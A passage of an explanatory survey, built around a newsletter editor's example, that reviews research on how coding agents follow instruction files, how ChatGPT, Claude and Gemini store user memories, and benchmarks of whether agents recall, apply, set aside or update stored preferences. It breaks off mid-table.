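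Across five libraries, none of the versions built by Gemma 4, a small open model, passed all the original tests, while 13% of GPT-5.4's versions did. GPT-5.4's success rate was highest when the file included rebuilding steps (16.25%) and lowest when it included implementation details (6.25%). The best results came from files with one to three categories, and including more did not reliably help.

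These differences are small in absolute terms. Each category appeared in 80 of GPT-5.4's files, so 16.25% is 13 successes, only three more than for files with testing instructions. The researchers ran each combination once, and the generated files sometimes included material from categories they were supposed to omit. Rebuilding a library from a description also differs from ordinary work, where the agent can read the existing code. The study is a reason to doubt that a more complete file is always better, but developers can't use it to decide which categories to include.

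### Working code and code written as the developer wants

All the success rates above come from test suites, which run a program and check what it does. A test suite for Mara's program would detect a blank email, but it would not normally detect a badly named function or a missing line in CHANGES.txt, though both would violate the instruction file. Gloaguen and colleagues deliberately avoided tests that depended on choices such as function names, unless the task required them. This is sensible for checking whether code works, but an agent therefore got no credit for following the developers' naming rules.

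*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether an agent's code passed tests and whether the agent followed the project's norms. In one example, an agent added an option to Jinja, a Python library for producing text from templates. Its code passed all 171 tests, but it did not add the changelog entry that the project's contributor guide requires. The task description hadn't mentioned the changelog.

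RepoNorm searches a project's documentation, settings and code for rules on tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar matters, which its developers call contribution norms. It checks these rules against the evidence and writes them up as notes with conditions and exceptions. The developers gave three models 121 tasks with and without the notes, then used automated checks to measure compliance with the rules.

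| Model | Contribution norms met, without notes | With notes | Tasks passing all tests, without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 49.2% | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 33.3% | 30.6% | 36.4% |

Compliance clearly improved for all three models, while the differences in test results were not statistically significant. Compliance with contribution norms changed by less than three points in either direction when agents received generated documentation that mainly explained the code. Agents apparently benefit more from being told what they must do than from a description of the project. Even with the notes, no model both passed the tests and met every applicable norm on more than 8.3% of tasks. The notes were checked more thoroughly than a typical instruction file, so the gains may not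 carry over to an ordinary AGENTS.md.

McMillan tested whether Claude Code follows a CLAUDE.md file by telling it to start every function with the comment "// @tracked". Without a file, Claude Code never did so in 1,669 functions, so any compliance had to come from the instruction. Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan detected no effect on compliance from lengthening the file (25 to 500 lines), moving the rule, splitting the instructions between files or adding a contradictory rule. The evidence that these changes made little difference was stronger for length and contradiction than for position and splitting.

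The odds that the agent added the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function it wrote in a session, although the decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. If the same happens with prose, Mara should check the later items in an issue most carefully. The result concerns only one trivial rule, so it doesn't contradict the finding that models follow each requirement less reliably when many apply to the same answer.

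Evidence from everyday development covers far more kinds of rules but is harder to interpret. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa et al., 2026) took instructions from real files and had a language model write a short program to check each one. It then ran these programs on changes that agents had made while the instructions were in force, and could check 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant changes, but they always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%.

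Some of this split reflects a lack of data, since half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes. But among instructions with at least five, 86% were still at one extreme or the other. The checking programs were a bigger problem, as only 71% of a sample of 94 correctly tested the instruction. Some were too strict, for example accepting only a filename that the instruction had given as an illustration, while many counted a change as compliant if they found nothing relevant in it. Instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that checks code style) had to be left out because obeying them leaves no trace in the code.

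Voria and colleagues also didn't compare their results with agents working without the files, so they can't show how often agents would have done the same thing anyway. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of rules for coding agents, addresses this by labelling whether each rule goes with or against what agents do unprompted, since a rule they would follow anyway only makes the file longer.

None of these studies asked developers whether they preferred the resulting code, so compliance with written rules is the closest available measure of whether the files conveyed what the developers wanted, though it misses anything they didn't write down. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* notes that vendors treat instruction files as advice and, for rules an agent must not break, recommend hooks, which are programs that run automatically at set points in the agent's work. Mara could use a hook to reject any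 draft over 900 words, but she would still have to judge the jokes herself.

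## How deployed assistants store preferences, and what an audit of their memory found

An instruction file contains only what someone chose to put in it. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also write and keep their own notes from users' conversations. If Mara grumbles in March that readers complained about a long issue, her assistant may still be writing short drafts in June, although she never wrote a rule and may not know that the assistant saved one.

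### From a passing remark to a later draft

A preference memory has five jobs:

1. It decides what to write. Mara types, "Cut this to 900 words, people are complaining again." The system can ignore this, store it as a fact about one issue, or store a general rule that her issues should stay under 900 words.
2. It merges new information with old. In December, Mara allows 1,200 words for a double issue. The system can add an exception, replace the old limit or keep two entries that contradict each other.
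3. It retrieves entries. When Mara asks for a draft, the system selects what seems relevant, for instance by comparing vectors, as CIPHER does.
4. It places those entries in the context, where the model can overlook them just as it can overlook a typed instruction.
5. It lets the user inspect, correct and delete what it holds.

When an ordinary January draft runs to 1,200 words, any of the first four steps could have failed. The system may never have stored the limit, or may have replaced it with the December exception. It may have stored the limit but not retrieved it, or the model may not have followed it once retrieved. Mara could check the first two possibilities with a list of everything in memory. To tell the other two apart, she would need to see which entries the system retrieved for that draft.

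### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, describes changes in how the model writes and updates memories. Saved memories, launched in April 2024, were a list of separate entries. The model wrote them during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", so it missed much of what users mentioned in passing. Entries also went out of date.

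In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. It automatically reviews many past chats and collects information that could be useful in future ones. For a year it supplemented the saved list, because it was not good enough to work alone.

The June 2026 rebuild of ChatGPT's memory is meant to do so. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the new version writes a prose profile with sections on subjects such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of facts. It also updates statements as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". In OpenAI's example of a stale memory, a user who has returned to California asks for takeout and gets a list of places open at 5:19 a.m. in Singapore.

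Constant revision suits facts that expire, such as the dates of a sponsor's campaign, but it suits standing rules less well because each rewrite could drop a condition like "except in double issues". OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember, since they stay until the user deletes them, while details from past chats can change. Mara's word limit belongs in saved memories or in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which work like a short instruction file.

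### OpenAI's scores for its own system

OpenAI has three aims for memory and tests each one. The first is to carry facts forward. If a user who once described an underwater camera asks what to buy for it, the model gets credit for using the right details. The second is to follow preferences, so that a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. Preferences include instructions about replies ("don't bring up Stan again"), personal constraints, and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco. The third is to stay current, which OpenAI tests with requests whose right answer depends on how much time has passed.

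| OpenAI's test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: with first version of dreaming | 2026: rebuilt dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reported most of these figures. The 2025 score for preferences comes from Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, and the 9.4% comes from *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* on AI Tool Briefing, a less established site.

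The gains are large on all three tests, but OpenAI designed the tests and describes them only through examples. It also doesn't say whether the three memory systems ran on the same model, so better models could account for part of the gains. Following preferences is now the weakest of the three, failing in more than a quarter of cases.

In all of OpenAI's examples, the right answer uses every valid preference. Stored preferences can make an answer worse, but such a test would not penalize a system that applied Mara's dry humor to everything. Even in OpenAI's own showcase, whether memory improved the answer is a matter of taste. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, the model with memory built the trip around wildlife photography and ranked the city's famous food halls low because the user disliked cramped seating. Some travelers would be grateful for this, while others would put up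 with the seating for the food.

### What ChatGPT users can see and delete

Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. A separate view called Sources can appear below a reply and list the chats, files or saved memories that helped personalize it. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains that the two are meant to complement each other. Together they would help Mara find out why her January draft was too long. The summary might show whether her length limit was saved, and Sources might show whether the model received it.

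OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of October 2026) says that the summary can omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for it, and that Sources may not show every factor behind a reply. So even if the word limit appears in neither, Mara can't be certain that it didn't affect the reply.

Deleting information from ChatGPT can take several steps. Suppose the battery maker stops sponsoring the newsletter and Mara wants ChatGPT to forget the sponsor. She can select "Don't mention this again", but this only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring it up, without deleting the information. To remove the sponsor completely, she has to delete it from the summary, the saved memories and every chat and file that mentions it, because deleting one copy may leave the others. She also has to disconnect her email if ChatGPT has access to it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up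 to 30 days.

Keeping something out of memory in the first place is easier. Temporary chats don't create or update memories, though they can still draw on existing ones unless the user chooses the unpersonalized kind. Users of personal accounts can also stop OpenAI from training its models on their chats and memories, through a setting separate from memory.

Some experienced users preferred the old list of saved memories. In *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a paying subscriber called saved memories "a notebook I controlled" and complained that the new system is poor at choosing what is important. In another thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a user described treating the list as "a lightweight configuration layer", much as programmers use an AGENTS.md file. Two complaints don't show how common this view is,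 especially since satisfied users seldom post. But both users wanted a memory whose contents they could predict, and a profile that the system rewrites is less predictable than a list. Users can switch back to saved memories where OpenAI offers the option.

An automatic memory can also store something a user mentioned only once, which is a looser standard than the ChatGPT users in the *Promptile* interviews applied.

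### Claude, Gemini and Meta AI

Claude also builds up its memory from conversations over time and adds an entry immediately when a user asks, as Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it* explains. Users can view these entries in their settings. Anthropic's *How does Claude's memory work?* lists what the memory is meant to hold, including the user's projects, the people in their life, and their communication preferences and working style.

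Anthropic sets stricter limits on sensitive topics. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for personal accounts, but saving sensitive topics is off. Claude never saves some information, such as government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, and it tells the user when it has to leave something out. However, resuming memory after pausing it also turns on memory for sensitive topics, according to Anthropic's help page.

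Gemini remembers earlier conversations only for adults with a personal account who let Google save their activity, according to Vonk's September 2026 comparison of the makers' help pages in *Which AI assistant?* (2026). Google also trains its models on saved activity, so Gemini users can't have the memory without allowing this. Users can write their own standing instructions as "saved info". Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, quotes Meta's description of its assistant app as "built to get to know you", which doesn't make clear who writes the memory or how much of it users can read.

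Memories can now move between some of these products as plain text. In March 2026, Google released a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into another assistant. That assistant writes out its stored memories, and the user pastes the result into Gemini. Gaertner points out that the text in Google's demonstration describes itself as "a durable synthesis" of one person's memories, though no person wrote it. Claude can also import and export memories, but Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls importing experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

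A preference written in plain words should survive the move, but the transferred text is one model's account of what it had stored, without the conversations behind it. If the first assistant misunderstood Mara, the second will start with the same mistake and no earlier chat in which she could trace it. She should edit the text before pasting it in, which may be the easiest time to do so because everything is on one page.

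### An audit of 2,050 saved memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines what ChatGPT had actually stored, whereas the companies describe what their systems are designed to store. It analyzes the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who requested them under the GDPR and then donated them for research. The GDPR is the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The donors came from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, and each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

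ChatGPT saves a memory by calling an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a trace in the chat history. Dash and colleagues searched for these traces and matched each one with the user's preceding message. They found 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the 80 donors. In conversations that produced memories, ChatGPT stored about one for every eleven messages.

The method captures only saved memories. Information that dreaming draws from past chats doesn't pass through this tool in the same way, so the audit describes the older list of saved memories better than the profile ChatGPT now writes. The donors were also fairly heavy users, nearly all from the United States and Europe, and willing to share private conversations. People unwilling to do so might tell ChatGPT different things.

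#### Who asked for the memories

Dash and colleagues looked for words such as "remember", "save", "note that" and "forget" in the messages that triggered memories. Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, and 40 of the 65 people never made one. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT initiated the other 96% of memories itself.

Keywords are only a rough guide to whether someone asked an assistant to remember something. "From now on, keep it under 900 words" is such a request, but it contains none of the listed words. "How do I save this file?" contains one but doesn't ask the assistant to remember anything. The researchers' example keywords are all English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so if the full list had no translations, it would have missed their requests. The true share of requested memories may therefore be higher than 4%, but only a great many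 missed requests would change the overall finding.

OpenAI's rules allow this, since the company states that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. But it means these users had mostly shaped ChatGPT's memory of them by what they talked about rather than by deciding what to store. If Mara asks for help with a parody, she may be adding to the stored description of her taste.

#### Personal and psychological content

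Dash and colleagues gave GPT-4o the GDPR's definitions of personal data and had it label every memory. It labeled 28% of memories as containing personal data, such as names or details of someone's economic or social identity, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, such as health and religion. Health was the most common of these categories, and 35% of the people had something about their health in memory.

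OpenAI's documentation states that ChatGPT is trained not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o labeled about 144 memories as containing specially protected data. Even if these included all 84 memories that users had detectably asked for, about 60 sensitive memories would have been saved without a detectable request.

The percentages make these labels look more reliable than they are. Two of the researchers labeled 100 memories by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with GPT-4o only 74% of the time on average. For one category, GPT-4o answered "no" for 72% of all memories, and for the other, 93%. If the 74% refers to yes-or-no labels, a person who always answered "no" would have agreed with GPT-4o more often than the researchers did, about 82% of the time. The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT stored some sensitive information, but the shares could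 be quite inaccurate.

The labels for psychological content were more consistent, with 93% agreement between the researchers and GPT-4o. Dash and colleagues used seven categories from research on how people understand each other's minds, including emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs, and found at least one category in 52% of memories. Some of these memories are intimate, such as one recording that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure in major career decisions.

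However, the study counts preferences and goals as "desires", which appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, or about 38% of all memories. Much of what it classes as psychological is therefore information that a preference memory is meant to store. For example, "Mara prefers a dry tone" would count as psychological. Emotions appeared in only about 7% of all memories, which fits OpenAI's stated aim of storing lasting details rather than passing ones.

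#### Whether users had said it

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users had said. This figure is really an average share of words. For each memory, the researchers counted how many of its words also appeared in a comparison text, and they repeated this with longer and longer texts:

| Text compared with the memory | Average share of the memory's words found there |
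|---|---|
| The message that triggered the memory | 47% |
| All the user's messages so far in that conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus memories already written in that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from past conversations | 84% |

A longer text will contain more of any sentence's words by chance. The last two comparisons also include ChatGPT's own earlier notes, so a memory can score well by repeating one of them. The count also doesn't measure meaning. If Mara had written "No jokes in obituaries", the false memory "Mara wants jokes in obituaries" would share three of its five words with her message.

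In a second, more convincing test, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history, on a scale from 1 to 5. It rated 77% of memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The average rating was 4.25, and it was still 4.11 when GPT-4o could check each memory against only the user's messages in that conversation, so ChatGPT's earlier notes made little difference. Two researchers checked 50 memories and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time. Some of the unsupported memories were probably accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see, such as one containing the user's name.

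The weakly supported memories include requests that ChatGPT recorded as preferences. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." This is a reasonable guess, but the user might have been choosing music for someone else. Accurate memories can also be useless. ChatGPT recorded that one user had "reverted the Senate's ability to dissolve the House in their model". The user had said this, but it seems unlikely to help in later conversations.

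The donors never judged the memories. In Shaikh and colleagues' trials of general user models, participants at least marked which statements about them were correct. Asking the donors to do a similar check could have separated the memories they were glad to have stored from those that were only accurate.

#### Asking without leaving a trace

Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that warns users what a message might reveal and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The researchers tested it on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to store a memory. GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of the reworded messages revealed less about the user, and the researchers found the replies to them still useful in about nine cases out of ten.

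The test was small, and general advice may be less useful when the right answer depends on the person. The tool also limits personalization by design. Mara could use it to ask about a medical worry without adding to her profile, but if she asked "How do newsletters handle corrections?" instead of "How should I handle corrections?", ChatGPT would be less likely to save her preferences for handling them.

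## Benchmarks of whether agents apply stored preferences correctly

Even a perfectly accurate memory helps Mara only if the agent uses it at the right time. Suppose her assistant has stored two true statements: her issues should stay under 900 words, and she likes a dry, slightly amused tone. Using them well takes four abilities:

1. Recalling a preference. Mara asks what her word limit is, and the agent answers 900.
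2. Acting on it unprompted. She asks for this week's issue without mentioning length, and the draft comes in under 900 words.
3. Leaving it aside where it doesn't belong. She asks for a botanist's obituary, and the agent drops the dry jokes. If it keeps them, that is over-application.
4. Updating it. In September she raises the limit to 1,000 words, and later drafts use the new limit.

PrefEval, an early benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model follows a preference that the user stated or implied earlier in a long conversation, such as not eating spicy food. It does not test whether the model can set a preference aside, according to the benchmark comparison in *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026). Newer benchmarks, some of which reuse PrefEval's material, test abilities that PrefEval does not, and 2026 models do much worse on some of these abilities than on recall.

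### From knowing to acting

If an agent ignores a preference, it may have forgotten it or may have failed to use it. To tell these apart, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and action on the same 1,000 preferences, which belonged to 50 invented people. For someone with a pollen allergy, the recall question was "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The action test asked for a location and packing list for a spring picnic. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer took the allergy into account better than an answer from the same model without memory. The main measure was:

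utilization rate = preferences recalled and acted on / all preferences recalled

The people stated each preference outright, mentioned it in passing while asking for something else, or implied it through what they did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the whole history in its context, recalled 99.3% of the stated preferences, 80.4% of the implied ones and 49.0% of those mentioned in passing. Implied preferences were easier to recall than passing mentions because the conversation stayed on a related subject. Mara's remark that "people are complaining again" is the kind of passing mention that models miss.

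Claude had the highest utilization rate of the 16 systems, but on average it acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, acted on 16.3% of them when it had the full conversation history. With Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations, its rate rose to 54.6%. Utilization was lowest for health preferences and next lowest for emotional ones, the two areas where a failure could do the most harm.

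Feng and colleagues then took 722 cases in which the model with Mem0 had recalled a preference without acting on it, and gave the model progressively more help. In 30.7% of cases, supplying the original conversation excerpt was enough, so the memory had failed to retrieve it. In another 53.0%, the model succeeded only when the researchers stated the preference outright, as in "This user has a pollen allergy". In the remaining 16.2%, it failed even with the preference stated. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a stronger model would probably need less help. Still, the result is a reason for Mara to save "Keep ordinary issues under 900 words" as a rule instead of relying on the agent to infer it from an old conversation.

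The picnic test gives an agent credit only for using a stored preference, so an agent that mentioned pollen in every answer would score well.

### Preferences that hold only in some contexts

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell which of a user's preferences applies in the current situation. In one example, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, but welcomes computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The researcher never states this as a rule, but reveals it through feedback on the assistant's drafts over several conversations.

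The benchmark has 756 histories, each with eight past conversations and a new request. A language model generated the simulated users and their messages. Human annotators checked that the feedback revealed each preference, and the researchers revised about 9% of the histories by hand. In a third of the histories, the user's preferences are consistent. In another third, the user wants the opposite in a different context, and in the rest, the user's preference changes within the same context.

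Each model had to infer the preference behind the new request. GPT-4o broke the true preference and the model's guess into separate points and compared them. Precision is the share of guessed points that match the true preference, and recall is the share of true points that appear in the guess. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall.

The models' main difficulty was choosing the right conversations. When they received only conversations that matched the current context, their combined score for precision and recall rose by roughly 20 to 30 points. Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst guesses by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and found that 86% drew on the wrong context. When the researchers told the models the preference directly, all but the smallest wrote answers that scored at least 8.6 out of 10.

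Surprisingly, most models did best on the histories in which the user had changed their mind. They seem to have relied on the most recent conversations, which in those histories contained the user's current preference. An agent that did the same would go wrong if it had just helped Mara with two obituaries and then had to draft an ordinary issue. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may score higher.

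### Why always using a preference scores zero

*PairPref*, from September 2026, tests newer models on both sides of the problem at once. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the stored preference and the wording of the request the same, and changes only the circumstances. Suppose Mara asks for "150 words on Ruth Hale's career". In one version Hale is retiring, so the dry tone fits. In the other she has just died, so it doesn't. Lu and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes the two:

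selectivity = use where the preference fits − use where it does not

An agent that jokes in every retirement piece and every obituary scores 0 (100 − 100), as does an agent that never jokes (0 − 0). One that jokes in 80% of the retirement pieces and 20% of the obituaries scores 60. A benchmark containing only retirement pieces would give the agent that always jokes a perfect score.

The pairs cover 45 preferences on subjects such as food, films and daily routines. GPT-5.5 wrote them, and another model checked them. In one version, models chose among four ready-made replies: one that followed the preference, two that departed from it (with or without saying so), and one that was off topic. In the other, they wrote their own replies, which a language model judged. Both versions gave the models the stored preference directly, along with 15 other memories, so they did not have to find it.

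| Model | Choosing: use where it fits | Choosing: use where it doesn't | Selectivity | Writing: used it both times | Writing: both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 11.5% | 64.9 | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0% | 18.3% | 57.6 | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2% | 14.7% | 56.6 | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1% | 18.4% | 56.6 | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9% | 22.9% | 56.0 | 75.1% | 18.3% |
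| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4% | 23.0% | 53.5 | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6% | 20.3% | 51.3 | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1% | 57.4% | 17.7 | 92.0% | 3.6% |

Seven of the eight models did reasonably well at choosing from ready-made replies, but all eight usually applied the preference in both situations when they wrote their own. They did so even for pairs in which the same model had chosen correctly both times. The ready-made replies may have helped by reminding the models that they could set the preference aside.

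In one pair, the stored preference is for hand-poured, single-origin coffee. The user is at a market counter, can afford only the self-serve urn, and asks what to order. When choosing from a list of replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee. When writing its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and buy coffee later at another shop. The judge counted this as a failure, though a devoted coffee drinker might welcome the advice.

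The low scores for writing partly reflect strict rules. The second answer failed if it relied on the preference, even implicitly. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as "Choose X if alone, but Y if with company", which some users would find helpful. Two people who checked 200 pairs agreed almost perfectly on when the preference applied, but they saw revised versions of the pairs rather than the ones the models answered. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern that models overuse preferences far more when writing than when choosing.

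Retrieving fewer memories would not solve this. Cutting the list from 16 to five made four of the five models tested misapply the preference more often. A filter that checked whether the preference was relevant to the request let it through in both situations for 98.6% of pairs. Mara's taste in humor, for example, is relevant to any piece of writing, even when it shouldn't be used.

A stricter instruction, that a preference can be true without applying, helped somewhat. It lowered the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times from 71.0% to 54.0%, and raised the share in which it got both answers right from 17.9% to 26.8%. But in the multiple-choice version, it also made seven of the eight models use preferences less often when they did apply. Mara would probably do better to write the exception into the rule, such as "Dry tone, except in obituaries and corrections."

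### Four memory systems over four simulated months

Mara also has preferences about how the agent works with her. She may want it to fix typos without asking but check with her before writing to the sponsor. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemPABench, a benchmark that covers 14 such preferences, including how much the agent explains, how it asks for missing information and when it acts alone. Each preference can differ between work and private life.

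The four simulated users are based on characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, with names and places changed so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of the shows. Each user has 99 sessions with the agent over four simulated months. In five of these sessions, something goes wrong and the user changes a preference. The users never name a setting, so the agent has to learn their preferences from how they react to what it does. In a final test, the agent chooses a setting for each preference in each context. Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time.

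Li and colleagues tested four memory systems with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Three search for stored entries similar to the user's latest message. One of these keeps the raw messages, while Mem0 and MemOS extract memories from them. The fourth is a plain text file into which a model condenses old conversations. The agent reads the whole file every time, much as Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. The table gives averages over the four models.

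| Memory | Correct setting | Correct both at work and in private, where these differ | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search over raw messages | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Plain file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Agent told the correct setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Agents using the three search-based systems did no better than agents with no memory. In a sample of tests, these systems gave the agent an applicable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In the two cases that Li and colleagues traced, all three systems had stored the preference but did not retrieve it. One user had objected to an unrequested reminder, but a later search of the raw messages returned the reminder without the objection.

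This failure happens because the systems search by similarity. If Mara asks for an item about bats, the search returns entries about bats. It will miss her complaint that the agent emailed the sponsor without asking, which has nothing to do with bats, even though the complaint applies to the agent's next email. A file that the agent always reads avoids this problem.

But the file also led agents to apply preferences too broadly. One user told the agent, in a private matter, to take one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and three of the four models then applied it at work, where the user wanted tasks organized together. When preferences differed between work and private life, the agent applied the preference from one context in the other in 26.9% of cases. The drop from 21.8% to 14.4% is based on only 18 preferences, so the file may not be worse than no memory here,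 but it clearly didn't help. Mara could reduce the problem by keeping separate headings in her file, such as "Newsletter" and "Private email".

When told the correct setting, the agent nearly always chose it, but its replies did not always follow it. Among replies where the agent had chosen correctly, only 60% matched the setting well for five settings, including brief replies and hidden reasoning, compared with 95% for the other settings. One agent chose to hide its reasoning but then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:".

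### Answering with an old preference

When Mara raises her word limit from 900 to 1,000, the old number may remain in the conversation or the memory. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how models come to answer with such outdated values. In a simple test, they changed one value repeatedly and asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for the latest one. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values. The model made almost no errors on equally long texts in which the value never changed.

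The current value was still available inside the model. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read it from the model's internal state, and on wrong answers the classifier gave the correct value an average probability of 84.8%. The problem lay in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its context. In a simplified one-layer model, the probability of copying the current value is:

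P(current) = exp(s_c) / [exp(s_c) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_k)]

Here s_c is the attention score of the current value, and s₁ to s_k are the scores of the k old ones. Suppose Mara has changed her limit three times, and exp(s_c) is twice the exponential of each old limit's score. The current limit then gets 2 / (2 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 40%, which is more than the 20% each old limit gets but less than their combined 60%.

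Mentioning an old preference can lead a model to follow it again. In dialogues built from PrefEval's material, Guo and colleagues took a sentence that explicitly described a preference as past and moved it closer to the question. Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%, while GPT-4o made no such errors. Newer models fail when they have to track far more information. After 2,048 operations in a warehouse or software log, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, although nine of Opus's answers ran out of space. Both models got all 40 right when they were given the final state directly.

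Those logs are far more complicated than an editor's preferences. Mara's situation is closer to a set of 96 purchasing and scheduling problems with revised constraints, where four reasoning models each made the best decision in 88 to 95 cases. A current model will therefore probably handle one clearly announced change. Mara can make the change easier to follow by replacing the old rule in her file instead of adding a new one below it.

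### Changes that nobody announces

People often drop a preference without saying so. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells the assistant that she likes savory food. Later she talks about trying nearby bakeries, and eventually she mentions a sweet food she has grown to like. Her preference is first established, then uncertain and finally revised.

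The researchers asked people to choose between replies to 500 dialogues of this kind in five languages. When the preference was established, people chose the reply that simply acted on it 90.4% of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so 8.5% of the time, and mostly wanted the assistant to ask, check or offer options. Even after the preference was revised, only 26.2% chose the reply that switched to the new one, and most of the others again preferred a question or a choice of options.

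Eight models then replied to similar dialogues. The table shows how often they took an approach that people had found acceptable. When the task is to pick a reply, choosing at random would score 50%.

| State of the preference | Picking a reply | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

As in *PairPref*, the models recognized a suitable reply much more often than they wrote one. They acted mainly on the old preference in 59% of their replies when it was uncertain and in 52% when the user had revised it. GPT-5.4, the best model at writing suitable replies, took an acceptable approach 62% and 68% of the time, respectively. When Dey and colleagues told the models which approach to take, they followed it in 95% of replies, so the difficulty was in choosing the approach. Prompts that explained the approaches or supplied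 the history of the preference did not consistently help, but further training did.

Suppose Mara mentions twice that readers have praised longer pieces. These people would want an agent to ask whether the 900-word limit still holds, but the models in the study would more often keep to 900 words.

As one remedy, *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write each memory as a claim with its evidence, scope and status, which can be active, superseded or retracted. Mara's limit might be stored as "Issues stay under 1,000 words; evidence: her message of September 3; scope: ordinary issues; status: active." The system keeps the full history but passes on only the records that matter for the current request, so the agent doesn't have to sort old limits from new ones. The researchers report that it outperformed other memory systems on two benchmarks with changing preferences.

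### One agreement stored as a standing rule

A memory system may also record an agent's proposal as the user's own preference. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that accepts an invitation for a user and offers to accept all future ones when the calendar is free. In one version of the history, the user makes this the default. In another, the user ignores the offer and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. When a colleague's birthday invitation arrives months later, the agent should accept it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

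In one experiment, the researchers varied the user's response to 40 such proposals and checked what three memory systems stored. The table gives the average share of retained memories that recorded the proposal as a general preference, with examples from various scenarios.

| User's response | Example | Stored as a general preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as a standing rule | "Yes, exactly. Always do that for me" | 0.75 |
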